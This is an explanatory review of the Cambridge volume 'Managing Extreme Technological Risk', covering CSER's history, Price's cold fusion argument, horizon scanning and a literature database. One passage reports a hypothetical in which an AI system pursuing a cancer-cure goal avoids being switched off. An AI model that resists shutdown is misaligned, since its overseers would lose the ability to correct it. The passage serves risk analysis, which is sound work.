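# Managing Extreme Technological Risk (2024): the Cambridge volume on how to study and govern catastrophic risks

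## The book and the research programme behind it

*Managing Extreme Technological Risk* (2024) is a collection of eight chapters on how to study and govern technologies that could cause a global catastrophe, including artificial intelligence and biotechnology. Its editor, Catherine Rhodes, specialises in the international governance of biotechnology. World Scientific published the hardback, of about 260 pages, on 10 June 2024, nearly three weeks after the e-book. The contributors report on a research project of the same name at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). The book shortens the project's name to METR, but the project is unrelated to METR, the organisation that evaluates AI models.

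The publisher hopes the book will reach researchers, policymakers, technologists, regulators, the general public and the effective altruism community, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good. Most of the contributors are insiders. Rhodes managed the project, the philosopher Huw Price co-founded the centre, and at least five of the other seven authors have worked there or written on its behalf. The book is therefore the participants' own account, with both their first-hand knowledge and their partiality.

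The chapters of *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* run as follows:

1. Rhodes introduces the volume.
2. Sundaram and Currie (2024), in *Extreme Risk and the Culture of Science*, take up two challenges for scientific culture, with sections on ambiguous science, standards and policy.
3. Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, looks back on ten years of following cold fusion, the disputed claim that nuclear reactions can occur near room temperature, and asks what the case teaches about unpopular warnings.
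4. Luke Kemp writes on foreseeing extreme technological risk.
5. Beard and Kaczmarek (2024), in *Evaluating Extreme Technological Risk*, apply the idea of a social contract between generations, with sections on obligations to the past, to the future and to humanity as a whole.
6. Rhodes writes on responsibility for biological and biotechnological risk.
7. Belfield (2024), in *A Decade of Responsible Innovation by the AI Community 2012–2022*, reviews the field's record on responsible innovation, the idea that those who develop a technology should anticipate its effects and steer it accordingly.
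8. Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2024), in *From Evaluation to Action*, give a short history of the project and pose seven questions about managing extreme technological risk.

Rhodes gave some contributors far more space than others. Price's chapter is 61 pages long and the closing chapter is 50, so together they fill nearly half the book.

### Extreme technological risk and existential risk

An extreme technological risk is the chance that a technology causes a global catastrophe, up to human extinction. The threshold for a global catastrophe is a matter of convention. *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, which Avin, Sundaram and colleagues submitted to a UK parliamentary committee on CSER's behalf, cites two: the loss of at least a tenth of the human population, and a lower one of more than ten million deaths. With eight billion people alive, a tenth is 800 million, eighty times the lower threshold.

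*Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2018 introduction to a special issue of the journal *Futures*, follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential risk as one that threatens either the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Avin and colleagues class the Black Death as a global catastrophe, but it was not an existential one because humanity recovered. An asteroid strike could be existential without involving any technology.

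Usage is looser in practice. CSER's *About us* page gives the centre's aim as reducing the risk of "human extinction or civilizational collapse", without the word "permanent". A collapse from which people recovered after a few centuries would fall within that aim but outside Bostrom's definition. CSER also stretches "technological" to cover human activity in general, and its project description lists climate change and ecological collapse alongside nuclear war, engineered pandemics and advanced AI.

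*Playing with Technological Dominoes* (Hebden 2015) gives an example from biotechnology. It describes a CSER seminar about experiments in which researchers in the Netherlands and the United States mutated the H5N1 bird flu virus until it could pass through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu studies. Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist, combined the low chance of an accidental release with the toll of the pandemic that might follow, which could exceed a billion deaths. He estimated at least 2,000 expected deaths for every year that one laboratory does such work. (For a pandemic that kills one billion people, that corresponds to a 1 in 500,000 chance.) He thought the work would be too dangerous even if the true figure were a thousand times lower. Derek Smith, a Cambridge biologist and co-author of the original H5N1 study, replied that governments need the knowledge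 to judge which mutations matter, how well vaccines work, and whether to spend millions on preparing for a pandemic that could arise naturally.

Lipsitch's argument does not depend on the accident being likely, and nobody can check the probability by waiting for repeated accidents. This difficulty is typical of extreme technological risks. But even a billion deaths would leave most of humanity alive, so on Bostrom's definition this case becomes existential only if the survivors could never rebuild.

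Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then CSER's executive director, gave an example of AI risk in an interview from about 2017, published by the project's funder, Templeton World Charity Foundation. Suppose designers ask a powerful autonomous system to cure a type of cancer and leave it some freedom over the method, since they do not know the method themselves. If the system avoids whatever would stop it from reaching the goal, it may also avoid being switched off. People could therefore lose the ability to correct it even if nobody gave it a harmful goal, and if they permanently lost that ability over a powerful enough system, the risk would be existential. Ó hÉigeartaigh added that AI was not yet capable enough to threaten humanity, and that hardly any expert then expected general AI, with abilities as broad as a person's, in under 20 years.

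### How the project came about

In 2011, on the way to a conference dinner in Copenhagen, Price happened to share a taxi with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Tallinn told him that he spent much of his time persuading people to pay attention to the risk from AI. Price later told the University of Cambridge that Tallinn, in his pessimistic moments, thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease. Price was struck to hear this from a practical person in the industry. He introduced Tallinn to Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, who had published a book on catastrophic risk, *Our Final Century*, in 2003. According to Hebden, Rees's influence widened the agenda beyond AI to synthetic biology, runaway climate change and geoengineering.

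Price dates the plan for a centre to conversations among the three men, with others, in the spring of 2012. In one of them he remarked to Rees that people regarded some of the subjects they wanted to study as "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said that this was why the project mattered: serious risks might be going without attention because of their reputation. From then on the founders wanted CSER to act as a "reputational counterweight". They would use Cambridge's standing, and that of their supporters, to move neglected subjects towards respectability, and researchers could then work out which risks needed attention and which they could safely leave alone. (Price later coined the term "reputation trap" for a subject so disreputable that anyone who examines it with an open mind loses standing.)

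The centre's website went live in June 2012, and the university gives November 2012 as the founding date. Price told Hebden that the founders had filled the advisory board with extremely well-respected people to counter any perception of flakiness. Stephen Hawking was one of them.

Prestige can get a mistaken warning heard as easily as a sound one, so the plan depends on telling them apart afterwards. Its success is also hard to measure. By 2015 Price thought that AI risk had become much more mainstream than two years before, "partly thanks to CSER". The evidence probably doesn't support a stronger claim, since Hebden also reports that the founders of DeepMind, who hardly needed Cambridge's name to be heard, had begun to voice concerns of their own.

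CSER's first postdoctoral researchers arrived only in September 2015, and the main grant began the next month. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's public record of the award, *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, lists $2,744,668 for the three years to September 2018, with Price as director.

Price writes that the application had five subprojects. CSER's job notices name four, three of them in *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015). Researchers on "Evaluation of extreme technological risk" would ask how far cost-benefit analysis can cope with small probabilities of enormous outcomes, and how to count the interests of future generations. Those on "Extreme risk and the culture of science" would start from the hypothesis that scientific culture is in some ways badly suited to managing such risks, and would consider "tweaking" scientific practice in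 response. "Responsible innovation and extreme technological risk" was about how to make developers more aware of risk without discouraging innovation.

The fourth, according to CSER's *Horizon-scanning and Foresight Research Associate*, was "Horizon-Scanning and Foresight for Extreme Technological Risk". A horizon scan is a structured exercise in which experts propose, score and discuss emerging issues to find those that deserve early attention.

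The fifth subproject was probably decision theory and AI, although CSER's notices do not list it. Ó hÉigeartaigh mentioned it among the topics of the project's five postdocs. CRASSH's *Yang Liu*, a profile from the Cambridge humanities centre that hosted CSER, says the project paid for Liu's research, which included decision theory and the philosophy of AI. The book has chapters that recognisably build on each of the four named subprojects, but no chapter title mentions decision theory.

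In October 2015 CSER advertised one more post, for an academic project manager who would co-ordinate the centre's projects and maintain its links with other academics, industry and policymakers. Rhodes held the job from 2016 to 2020 and was also the centre's executive director from 2019 to 2021. The work outlasted the grant's original term, and in 2018 CSER was still hiring for the foresight subproject, with funding until August 2020. Templeton World Charity Foundation then supported a successor, *A Science of Global Risk*, and described the earlier project as its pilot.

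### What "academic engineering" means

World Scientific's blurb describes the project as both a research programme and an exercise in "academic engineering". The publisher does not define the phrase, but one selling point it lists for *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* is that the contributors examine how to build a research community, whereas other authors have concentrated on defining and classifying the risks. Academic engineering therefore probably means deliberately building a field by recruiting people, bringing them together across disciplines, and connecting them with those who make technology and policy.

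The comparison with engineering also fits the method in the grant description. The team would draft a preliminary model of the components needed to study and manage these risks, put some of it into practice, and revise it based on what worked and what failed. Price told Hebden that the overall goal was to write a manual, "metaphorically speaking", for managing such risks.

CSER's first recruitment drive, in 2015, showed why a field might need to be built. Leplen, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, could not tell from the advertisement whom the centre wanted. The named supervisors were an economist, a conservation biologist and a geographer. Leplen wondered which university department should house "things that might possibly go wrong that would make us all die", and what job a postdoc in such a subject could hope for two years later. Price replied, in an answer posted by Ó hÉigeartaigh, that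 the subject was still taking shape and that the recruits would help to design it. He expected them to publish mainly in the journals of their home disciplines and to make their careers there. This protected the recruits' career prospects and spread interest in extreme risk into established fields.

*Existential Risk*, the University of Cambridge's submission on CSER to the UK's national assessment of research, lists two international conferences, more than 35 expert workshops and more than 60 visitors. These totals cover the whole centre, and the university had every reason to present them well. They are evidence of effort, but they don't establish whether anyone understands the risks better as a result. Nor do they test CSER's founding hypothesis that collaborative, interdisciplinary work within one centre would uncover new insights. Testing it would require knowing what the same researchers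 would have found in their own departments.

The 2018 special issue of *Futures* is better evidence because readers can examine the community's work directly. It grew out of a conference partly funded by the Templeton grant, and its editors, Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, included authors who disagreed with the field's habits. Several objected to the focus on single "knock-out" events such as asteroid impacts or superintelligent AI, and argued that civilisation could also fail slowly, through stresses that build on one another. Christine Aicardi and colleagues called speculation about general AI somewhat premature and a distraction from the social effects of narrower systems. The editors replied that a field can study near and distant dangers at once. AI's progress since then has weakened the claim that such speculation is premature, but not the worry about neglected harms.

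In one paper in the issue, Natalie Jones and two co-authors recommended an all-party parliamentary group to represent future generations, and they launched one in January 2018.

### When the chapters were written, and which are free to read

The book's material is older than its 2024 publication date suggests. Price released his chapter as a preprint in January 2022. He calls it a ten-year progress report, and much of it reproduces pieces he wrote in 2015, 2017 and 2019. Belfield reviews the decade ending in 2022.

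The closing chapter, by Sundaram and colleagues, also seems to go back to that year. *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, whose abstract CSER published in June 2022, has the same subject and seven-question structure. The questions include how to choose which risks to prioritise, what harm the field itself might do, and how diverse its members are. The paper looks like an earlier version of the chapter, although CSER does not describe it as one.

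Most of today's AI policy came after the decade Belfield covers. Governments held their first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, and the European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024.

World Scientific sells access to the book, and one Australian retailer lists the e-book at 119.99 dollars. The publisher offers chapter 2, by Sundaram and Currie, as a free sample. Price's chapter is free as a preprint, which may differ in detail from the printed text. CSER links to the full text of *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, the nearest free substitute for chapter 8. The publisher offers Rhodes's two chapters and those by Kemp, Belfield, and Beard and Kaczmarek only for purchase. These authors' earlier papers can show how they approached their subjects, but not what they argued in the book.

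## How science should treat unlikely warnings

In chapter 3 of the book, Price asks how plausible a strange warning must be before scientists should spend time on it. His argument, as the preprint gives it, has four steps:

1. A new technology has no record of past disasters. The first person to notice a danger will therefore have thin data and will have to speculate.
2. Speculating can cost scientists their standing. Whoever raises the alarm looks like a doomsayer and holds an unorthodox view as well, and colleagues who look into the claim risk falling into the reputation trap too.
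3. Wrongly dismissing a true warning of catastrophe would be extremely costly. Science usually corrects its mistakes in the end: Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, whose claim that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers met with ridicule, went on to win a Nobel Prize. That delay presumably cost patients some years of better treatment. A similar delay over a new route to a pandemic could cost millions of lives.
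4. The more is at stake, the less likely a claim needs to be before scientists look into it.

The conclusion is about attention, not belief. A scientist can think a warning is probably false and still think it deserves a look.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

The last step draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas, whose work on inductive risk helped inspire this part of the Cambridge programme. Inductive risk is the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, weighed by the harm each error would do. In a passage that Price quotes, Douglas compares an emergency room with a court. Doctors accept a high rate of false positives because they would rather examine many healthy people than send home one who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts let some guilty people go because convicting an innocent person is the worse mistake. Douglas argues that scientists should meet the same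 standards as everyone else and consider the consequences of their errors.

Price states his rule only in words, but it is easy to write as an inequality. Scientists should investigate a claim when

p × L > C

where p is the probability that the claim is true, L is the loss that investigating would avert if it is true, and C is the cost of investigating. Dividing by L gives the height of the bar: p must exceed C/L.

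Suppose, using invented figures, that a study costs $10 million. If it would avert a loss of $100 million, the claim needs a probability above 1 in 10 to justify the study. If it would avert a loss of $100 billion, a probability above 1 in 10,000 is enough. The loss used in this calculation should include only the damage the study is expected to prevent. If the study in the $100 billion case had only a one in ten chance of exposing the danger in time, the expected saving would be a tenth as large and the threshold would rise to 1 in 1,000.

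In Price's view, the rule also shifts the burden of proof. A captain needs good reason to be confident that there are no icebergs, and seeing "no compelling reason" to expect them is not enough.

### The cold fusion case

Price uses cold fusion as evidence. On 23 March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference in Utah that they had achieved nuclear fusion on a tabletop. They had passed a current through heavy water, using a palladium electrode that absorbs deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen), and measured more heat than they thought chemistry could explain. Many laboratories tried to reproduce the result, and most failed. A year later the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Farewell (Not Fond) to Cold Fusion".

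Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) retell this history from inside the field in *Gatekeeping*, and they call their account "partial", meaning both incomplete and biased. Messinger and Metzler belong to an MIT team in a US government programme on cold fusion. They also had support from the Anthropocene Institute, whose president, according to Price's preprint, had invested in Brillouin Energy, a company trying to commercialise cold fusion.

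Messinger and colleagues think the failed replications of cold fusion showed less than people assumed. Fleischmann and Pons had not published enough detail for anyone to copy their experiment, and they reported extra heat in only 10–20% of their electrodes. At that rate, even a perfect copy of the celebrated attempt at MIT, which tested just one electrode, would have shown no extra heat at least four times in five. But Norman Ramsey, who co-chaired the US Department of Energy's 1989 review, pointed out in its preamble that believers can use this kind of defence against any good experiment that finds no fusion, by saying it failed for unknown reasons.

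In a 2015 essay, which his chapter reproduces, Price argued that the rejection of cold fusion had become circular. He said that scientists ignored new positive results because they believed cold fusion was pseudoscience, and that they believed this because the 1989 attempts had failed.

There is decent evidence that people who took cold fusion seriously suffered professionally. According to Messinger and colleagues, the Nobel laureate Julian Schwinger submitted a theoretical paper on cold fusion to *Physical Review Letters* in August 1989, met what he called contempt, and resigned from the American Physical Society. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory, said decades later that others who had tried the work considered it "a career ender". None of this bears on whether cold fusion is real, since a disreputable field can also be wrong.

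Price proposed 5% as the probability at which cold fusion would deserve serious attention, since hardly anyone would ignore a 1 in 20 chance of interesting new physics, let alone of carbon-free energy. He called this figure generous to his critics, and by his own rule it is. Google had spent about $10 million on the question by 2019. At that cost, 5% is the right threshold only if a successful search would be worth $200 million. If it would be worth $1 trillion (again an invented figure), the threshold falls to 1 in 100,000. His critics mostly accepted the rule but put the probability far below 5%.

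Several critics bet money against Price at long odds. The bets concerned Andrea Rossi, an Italian engineer who claimed that his "E-Cat" reactor produced useful amounts of heat, and Robert Godes of Brillouin Energy. Price would win if, after three years, at least one of them had produced evidence that made substantial excess heat more than 50% likely. By March 2019 Price had given up on Rossi, citing evidence of dishonesty, but he thought it "greatly more likely than not" that Brillouin had what it claimed. A few months later, three judges, all physicists, decided against him on both inventors.

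By Price's account, the judges were more open than some of his opponents to the idea that the field met the lower threshold. Their verdict doesn't settle whether it did, because they were applying a 50% standard. But it does count against Price's judgement of the evidence, and the rule is only as reliable as the estimate of p used in it. His later forecast looks doubtful too. In the preprint he gave at least 80% credence to the claims of a Japanese company, Clean Planet, and quoted a report that its boiler would reach the market in 2023. In January 2026 Messinger and colleagues, who think the company is doing well, were still writing that it or a rival might one day release a working prototype.

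The closest thing to a fair test of the rule is a cold fusion research programme that Google began funding in 2015, which grew to about 12 projects and 30 researchers. Google kept the work confidential until 2019, when some of the researchers reported in *Nature* that they had found no evidence of cold fusion. They had also been unable to create the conditions in which it is supposed to occur. They did develop instruments that measure heat in extreme conditions, and they learned more about metals loaded with hydrogen.

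Price cared more about Google's decision to look than about the null result. But the result also matters, because a careful search that finds nothing should lower p, and enough such searches should bring a claim back below the threshold for investigation. Price never says when to stop investigating. Messinger and colleagues object that Google's teams, like those of 1989, lacked the details they needed for a true replication. If that objection can always be made, null results will hardly lower p, and the investigation need never end.

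The US energy research agency ARPA-E has a better design for ending it. At a 2021 workshop on the field, it acknowledged that there was still no widely accepted experiment that worked on demand. It then put about $10 million into eight projects and asked the teams to concentrate on signs of nuclear reactions, such as neutrons and gamma rays, because measurements of excess heat are easy to dispute. It aimed to produce one repeatable experiment or rule out the effect. Messinger and colleagues say that early reports are encouraging, though two of the three researchers work in the programme.

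Messinger and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the gatekeepers who dismissed cold fusion in 1989 were imprudent, highly probable that they threw out some interesting science, and uncertain whether they also threw out a useful technology. The charge of imprudence is too sweeping. Messinger and colleagues criticise the 1989 government panel for asking whether there was convincing evidence for cold fusion rather than whether there was convincing evidence against it. Yet the panel, while opposing a special programme, was sympathetic to modest support for carefully focused experiments, and the members of a 2004 review agreed almost unanimously that agencies should consider well-designed proposals. Both positions are roughly what a low bar requires. If something went wrong, it was that agencies did not provide the money, as some researchers in the field complain.

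### Price's four recommendations

Price draws four recommendations from the case, which he offers mainly with claims about catastrophic risk in mind:

1. Turn Douglas's point into a maxim as familiar as "correlation is not causation". He suggests "High stakes/low bar".
2. Teach scientists and their institutions how reputation traps work, so that they can question their own reactions.
3. Discourage "epistemic slurs", words such as "crank" and "pseudoscience" that insult people as well as describing their claims.
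4. Practise epistemic humility: keep the door ajar for views that most experts reject, and defer to observers who are closer to the evidence.

The case for discouraging slurs is the easiest to support from history. In March 1990 David Lindley, an editor at *Nature*, wondered in print whether "unrestrained mockery" would have ended cold fusion sooner. As Messinger and colleagues note, his examples of the virtues of confident dismissal were Lord Kelvin on the age of the Sun and Ernest Rutherford on atomic energy, both of whom were wrong. Price concedes that the borders of science might be harder to police without such language, but replies that police officers would also find their work easier if they could use violence.

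Deferring to observers closer to the evidence is riskier advice, because most of the people closest to a fringe field already believe in it. The 2004 review is a better guide, because the government chose its 18 reviewers. One found the evidence for cold fusion completely convincing, and a third, including that one, were at least somewhat convinced. Price remarks that one in 18 is more than 5%, but the share of reviewers who believe a claim is not the probability that it is true.

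### Does the argument survive its critics?

The biologist Jerry Coyne attacked the 2015 essay on his blog, Why Evolution Is True, in *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)* (2015). He argued that scientists had rushed to repeat the experiment and failed, and that nobody had detected the gamma rays fusion should produce, so no reputation trap was needed to explain the rejection. Citing the physicist Ethan Siegel, he added that a supposedly independent test of the E-Cat was not independent, because Rossi had helped load the fuel and remove the products. Price had counted that test in Rossi's favour, so Coyne was right to be suspicious. Coyne also guessed that Templeton liked the essay because it disparaged the scientific establishment, but Templeton's motives do not affect the essay's argument.

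Coyne also pointed out that the first person to confirm cold fusion would win a Nobel Prize, which ought to attract people to the work. But everyone who tries suffers damage to their reputation, even though only someone who succeeds can win the prize. The incentives are even worse for warnings of catastrophe, because a correct warning produces nothing to sell, and if people heed it, the disaster that would have confirmed it doesn't happen.

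The more serious difficulty is how many claims a low bar would let in. Why Evolution Is True observes that there are a "gazillion" cranks for every neglected Galileo. If L is large enough, p × L exceeds C for almost any story about the end of the world, and a thousand studies at $10 million each would cost $10 billion. Price admitted in 2015 that he was not sure how to lower the bar without letting in too many claims.

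Part of the answer is for the cost, C, to include the better research that the same people and money could have produced, so that institutions compare claims with one another instead of holding each to a fixed test. Institutions can also spend in stages, beginning with a few days' reading and paying for laboratory work only if the claim survives. False positives waste money and damage credibility, and people may ignore a true warning from an institution that keeps endorsing false ones. Messinger and colleagues recall that *Nature* drew heavy criticism for publishing results in June 1988 that seemed to support homeopathy, which gave its editor reason to be hard on cold fusion nine months later.

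Price treats a missed benefit like a disaster, since for hungry sailors missing an island can be as deadly as hitting an iceberg. The arithmetic is the same, but other energy sources can partly replace one that science overlooked, and someone can reopen the question later, as Google did with cold fusion after a quarter of a century. Neither is possible after extinction. Cold fusion should also be easier to check, because a working reactor would settle the matter, whereas nobody wants to test a warning by waiting for the catastrophe. The cold fusion case therefore probably understates the harm that wrongly dismissing a warning could do and makes warnings look easier to test than they are.

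Choosing an unresolved case protects him from the charge of picking a winner with hindsight. He also argues that a reckless driver is to blame even if nobody gets hurt. But readers who think cold fusion is nonsense will conclude that the reputation trap worked as it should, and his lost bets give them little reason to reconsider. A single case, chosen because it fascinated him, also cannot show how often reputation hides a real danger.

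### The argument applied to AI

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, applied the argument to a *Nature* editorial of that year. The editorial had urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks, and had called stories about existential risk "fearmongering". Price said he was not taking a side on how dangerous AI is, but argued that the two sides do not carry equal burdens. Leading AI scientists such as Stuart Russell had raised the concern, and *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss it with the near-certainty that such stakes demand. Since no institution yet existed to judge these warnings, he thought influential journals had to share the responsibility for judging them.

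Price used commercial aviation to gauge how low the bar should be. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, and he suggested this as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that threatens the species. The comparison is loose, because airlines know their accident rate from millions of flights and AI has no such record. Nobody could show that a novel danger is less likely than 1 in 10 million, so nobody applying this standard could ever set aside a warning of extinction.

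Price doesn't need such an extreme figure. When several leading experts in a field take a danger seriously, a probability of a few per cent is hard to rule out, and even 5%, the bar he proposed for cold fusion, might be enough to justify attention. The editorial's better point was that talk of future catastrophe could crowd out work on present harms. Price replied that governance has to deal with both and that a joined-up approach would waste less effort. He did not estimate how much attention each deserves, which is what the rule would have to determine. In October 2023, *Nature* printed a letter from him and Matthew Connolly arguing that AI governance must cover long-term risks as well.

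### Is science too cautious to look?

Chapter 2, by Sundaram and Currie, is also about the culture of science. Both had written on the subject before, and their earlier work shows where each started, but not which two challenges they chose for the book.

Currie, in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science*, gives a broader explanation than Price's for why unusual possibilities go unexamined. He distinguishes cold searches, in which researchers methodically work through ideas close to what they already believe, from hot searches, in which they jump to distant ones. Most people asked to continue the series 1, 3, 5, 7 say 9. Someone who relies less on habit might try 11, which is correct if the series is 1 followed by the odd primes. Currie defines a person's creativity as how likely that person is to try solutions far from their prior expectations.

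A community can be creative even if its members are not, as long as they start from widely scattered places. Currie illustrates this with a model in which scientists repeatedly choose between two gambling machines without knowing which pays better. If everyone sees everyone else's results, the whole group may settle too early on the worse machine. Restricting what each scientist can see keeps the group trying both machines for longer, but makes it somewhat less efficient.

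Currie then argues that modern science rewards cold searches. Following the philosopher Kyle Stanford, he traces this to three historical changes. Scientists became professionals who depended on the approval of their peers. After the Second World War, governments funded them through competitive, peer-reviewed proposals with goals fixed in advance. Large laboratories then made many junior researchers' careers depend on the risks one leader chose to take. The job market adds to the pressure. Currie cites a *Nature* editorial which says that only three or four in every hundred British PhD students will get a permanent university post, so for most of them an eccentric project would be a foolish risk.

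The reputation trap is only one of the obstacles Currie lists, so Price's remedies address only part of the problem. Scientists could stop calling each other cranks and still avoid unusual questions because nobody would fund or publish the answers. Currie adds that even respected insiders have a reason to stay silent. A hint of danger can drive money and recruits away from a whole field, so the people best placed to notice a problem may have the most to lose by mentioning it.

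Currie says that caution does little harm in much of science, but he thinks existential risks are different because many of them have no precedent. Researchers can estimate how often asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions occur from the geological traces they leave, but new technologies leave no such traces. He therefore wants a "well-adapted" science, whose standards and incentives suit the problem. According to a summary of the paper's later reprint, he wants research on existential risk to be multidisciplinary, pluralistic and opportunistic.

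Sundaram (2023) is more hopeful about what scientists themselves can do. She argues that research culture and self-governance already shape how technologies develop, and that a narrow view of governance overlooks many ways to make them safer.

Currie's diagnosis is plausible, but his argument is informal and he does not measure how much creativity science has lost. He calls his discussion of remedies a promissory note. He also concedes that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one, so it does not help a funder choose among outlandish proposals.

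## Finding risks early and deciding who is responsible

Price's rule covers what scientists should do once somebody has raised a warning. Chapter 4, *Foreseeing Extreme Technological Risk* (Kemp, 2024), is about finding dangers before that point. Kemp covers horizon scans and a bibliography called the Existential Risk Research Assessment, then proposes a "systems approach" as the next step. Readers without the book can use free papers that Kemp co-wrote on the scans and the bibliography, and an account of the systems approach by colleagues at CSER.

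### How a horizon scan works

Kemp, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, describe one of the Cambridge programme's scans in enough detail for others to repeat it:

1. **Collecting issues.** A panel of six recruited 38 experts from six continents, half of whom had not taken part in the previous scan. Each expert submitted two to five issues that seemed new, plausible and important. The panel asked for specific developments, such as a change in the rules for modified crops, and not whole fields. After merging duplicates, the organisers had 83 issues.
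2. **Scoring in private.** Each expert scored every issue from 0 to 1,000 and noted whether they had heard of it before. The organisers ranked the issues by average score and, after a few more mergers, kept the top 41.
3. **Checking.** At least two "cynics" researched each remaining issue in more depth.
4. **Discussing.** In October 2019, 25 of the experts met in Cambridge and spent about ten minutes on each issue. Whoever had proposed it stayed silent until three others had spoken.
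5. **Scoring again.** The experts scored anonymously a second time, with no pressure to agree, and the top 20 issues made the final list.

Some experts mark generously and others harshly, so the organisers converted every score into a z-score:

z = (x − m) / s

where x is the score, m is the average of all the scores that expert gave, and s is their standard deviation, a measure of how widely they vary. Suppose one expert's scores average 500 with a standard deviation of 200, and another's average 800 with a standard deviation of 50. A 700 from the first and an 850 from the second both become a z-score of 1.

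The ranking changed a great deal in the second round. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation was effective. But 13 of the 38 experts missed the workshop, so some of the change may come from a difference in who was voting. The new scores also aren't necessarily better than the old ones.

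On average, about 70% of the experts had already heard of each issue, and 69% for those on the final list. A scan is therefore better at choosing among known possibilities than at discovering unknown ones. The organisers tried to counter this by secretly asking two participants to act as devil's advocates and propose more speculative issues. Six of their nine proposals reached the shortlist and four reached the final 20, but 68% of the experts had heard of those too.

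The final list includes "cloud labs", which run experiments to order and may not ask about their purpose, and the malicious use of drugs that act on the brain. It also includes drought-tolerant crops and pig organs for transplants. Most of the 20 items have little to do with global catastrophe, because the experts were scanning bioengineering as a whole. Kemp and colleagues suggest a scan confined to catastrophic risks as one extension.

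### Do scans foresee anything?

The evidence that such exercises predict well is thin. Kemp and colleagues cite a review of a long-running health care exercise that used the Delphi technique, the older method from which theirs developed. Its predictions were accurate on 14 of 18 issues (78%), but that means little unless we know how surprising the predictions were. Kemp and colleagues also mention conservation scans that identified microplastics and cultivated meat about six years before the public noticed them, but these successes were chosen afterwards, with no count of the misses.

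We can roughly check the forecasts in an earlier bioengineering scan against later events. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, started with 70 issues from 27 British and American experts. The experts expected human genome editing to matter within five years, and a year later the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited twins. They thought technology platforms for fighting new pandemics, which developers can adapt from one disease to another, were more than ten years away. By May 2020 developers were already using such platforms for many of the candidate vaccines against COVID-19, so the experts had chosen the right subject but badly misjudged the timing.

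The 2020 list also differs substantially from the 2017 one, even though half the experts were the same. A broader definition of bioengineering accounts for only two of the new issues. Research had advanced in three years, but some of the difference probably comes from which experts took part. Kemp and colleagues accept that the results reflect the participants.

The case that scans influence what people do is stronger. Wintle and colleagues report that a similar exercise in Antarctic science led to roadmaps that later guided national investment. A scan can be useful in this way even if its forecasts are poor, as long as it draws attention to something worth preparing for.

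### The Existential Risk Research Assessment

Unlike a horizon scan, which starts from what experts happen to know, the Existential Risk Research Assessment starts from published research. In *Accumulating Evidence Using Crowdsourcing and Machine Learning*, a reprint of a 2020 paper, Shackelford, Kemp and colleagues (2024) explain how they built the assessment.

A program searches Scopus, a database of academic literature, for phrases such as "human extinction" and "global catastrophe". Volunteers read the titles and abstracts and label each publication relevant or irrelevant. A relevant publication must deal explicitly with human extinction, the collapse of civilisation, or a catastrophe that would kill at least about ten million people. The researchers train a neural network on 80% of the labelled abstracts, using the first 200 words of each, and test it on the other 20%. The network then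 estimates how likely each new publication is to be relevant. Volunteers receive the most likely ones by email every month, and a person must assess each publication before it enters the bibliography.

By the end of August 2018, 51 people had assessed 10,001 publications, and at least one person had judged 2,313 of them relevant.

Shackelford and colleagues measured the network's accuracy in two ways. Recall is the share of relevant publications that the network catches, and precision is the share of the publications it flags that really are relevant. Accepting less likely candidates raises recall and lowers precision, so they offer three settings. They applied each to 2,758 publications that nobody had yet assessed:

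| Setting | Recall | Precision | Publications flagged | Estimated number relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

With the high-recall setting, people would have to read fewer than half of the publications and would miss about 4% of the relevant ones. If false negatives are as harmful as Price argues, this setting is the right one.

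The 96% measures agreement with human labels, and the people who assigned them often disagreed with each other, so it is less impressive than it looks. For every publication that one person called relevant, roughly one other person called it irrelevant. Of the 5,961 publications that at least two people assessed, only 628 got two or more votes for relevance.

The search causes bigger gaps. Scopus covers few books and leaves out Rees's *Our Final Century*. The keywords also favour papers that already mention catastrophe. If a virologist reported a worrying mutation without mentioning a global disaster, the search would probably miss the paper, and the volunteers' rules would exclude it anyway. The assessment is therefore a poor way to detect a danger that nobody has yet described as one. It does help researchers keep up with their own field, and CSER's *The Existential Risk Research Assessment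 (TERRA)* offers monthly updates going back to June 2019.

Shackelford and colleagues would like to build a "Doomsday Database" of the probability and impact of every class of risk, but they admit that it is hard to see how to develop one from a bibliography.

### The systems approach

Participants in the 2020 bioengineering scan kept returning to broad causes, such as who pays for research, how unequal its benefits are, and how separate technologies combine. None of these made the list, because none was specific enough to count as an issue. A method limited to narrow, separate issues will tend to leave out what connects them.

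The systems approach, as Avin and colleagues described it in evidence to Parliament, divides a catastrophe into three parts: damage to a critical system that people need to survive, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain it. In a pandemic, the disease attacks the human body, spreads through transport networks and personal contact, and becomes a catastrophe if nobody identifies and contains it in time. Governments can intervene separately in each part. Kemp was not among those who gave this evidence, and his version of the approach may differ.

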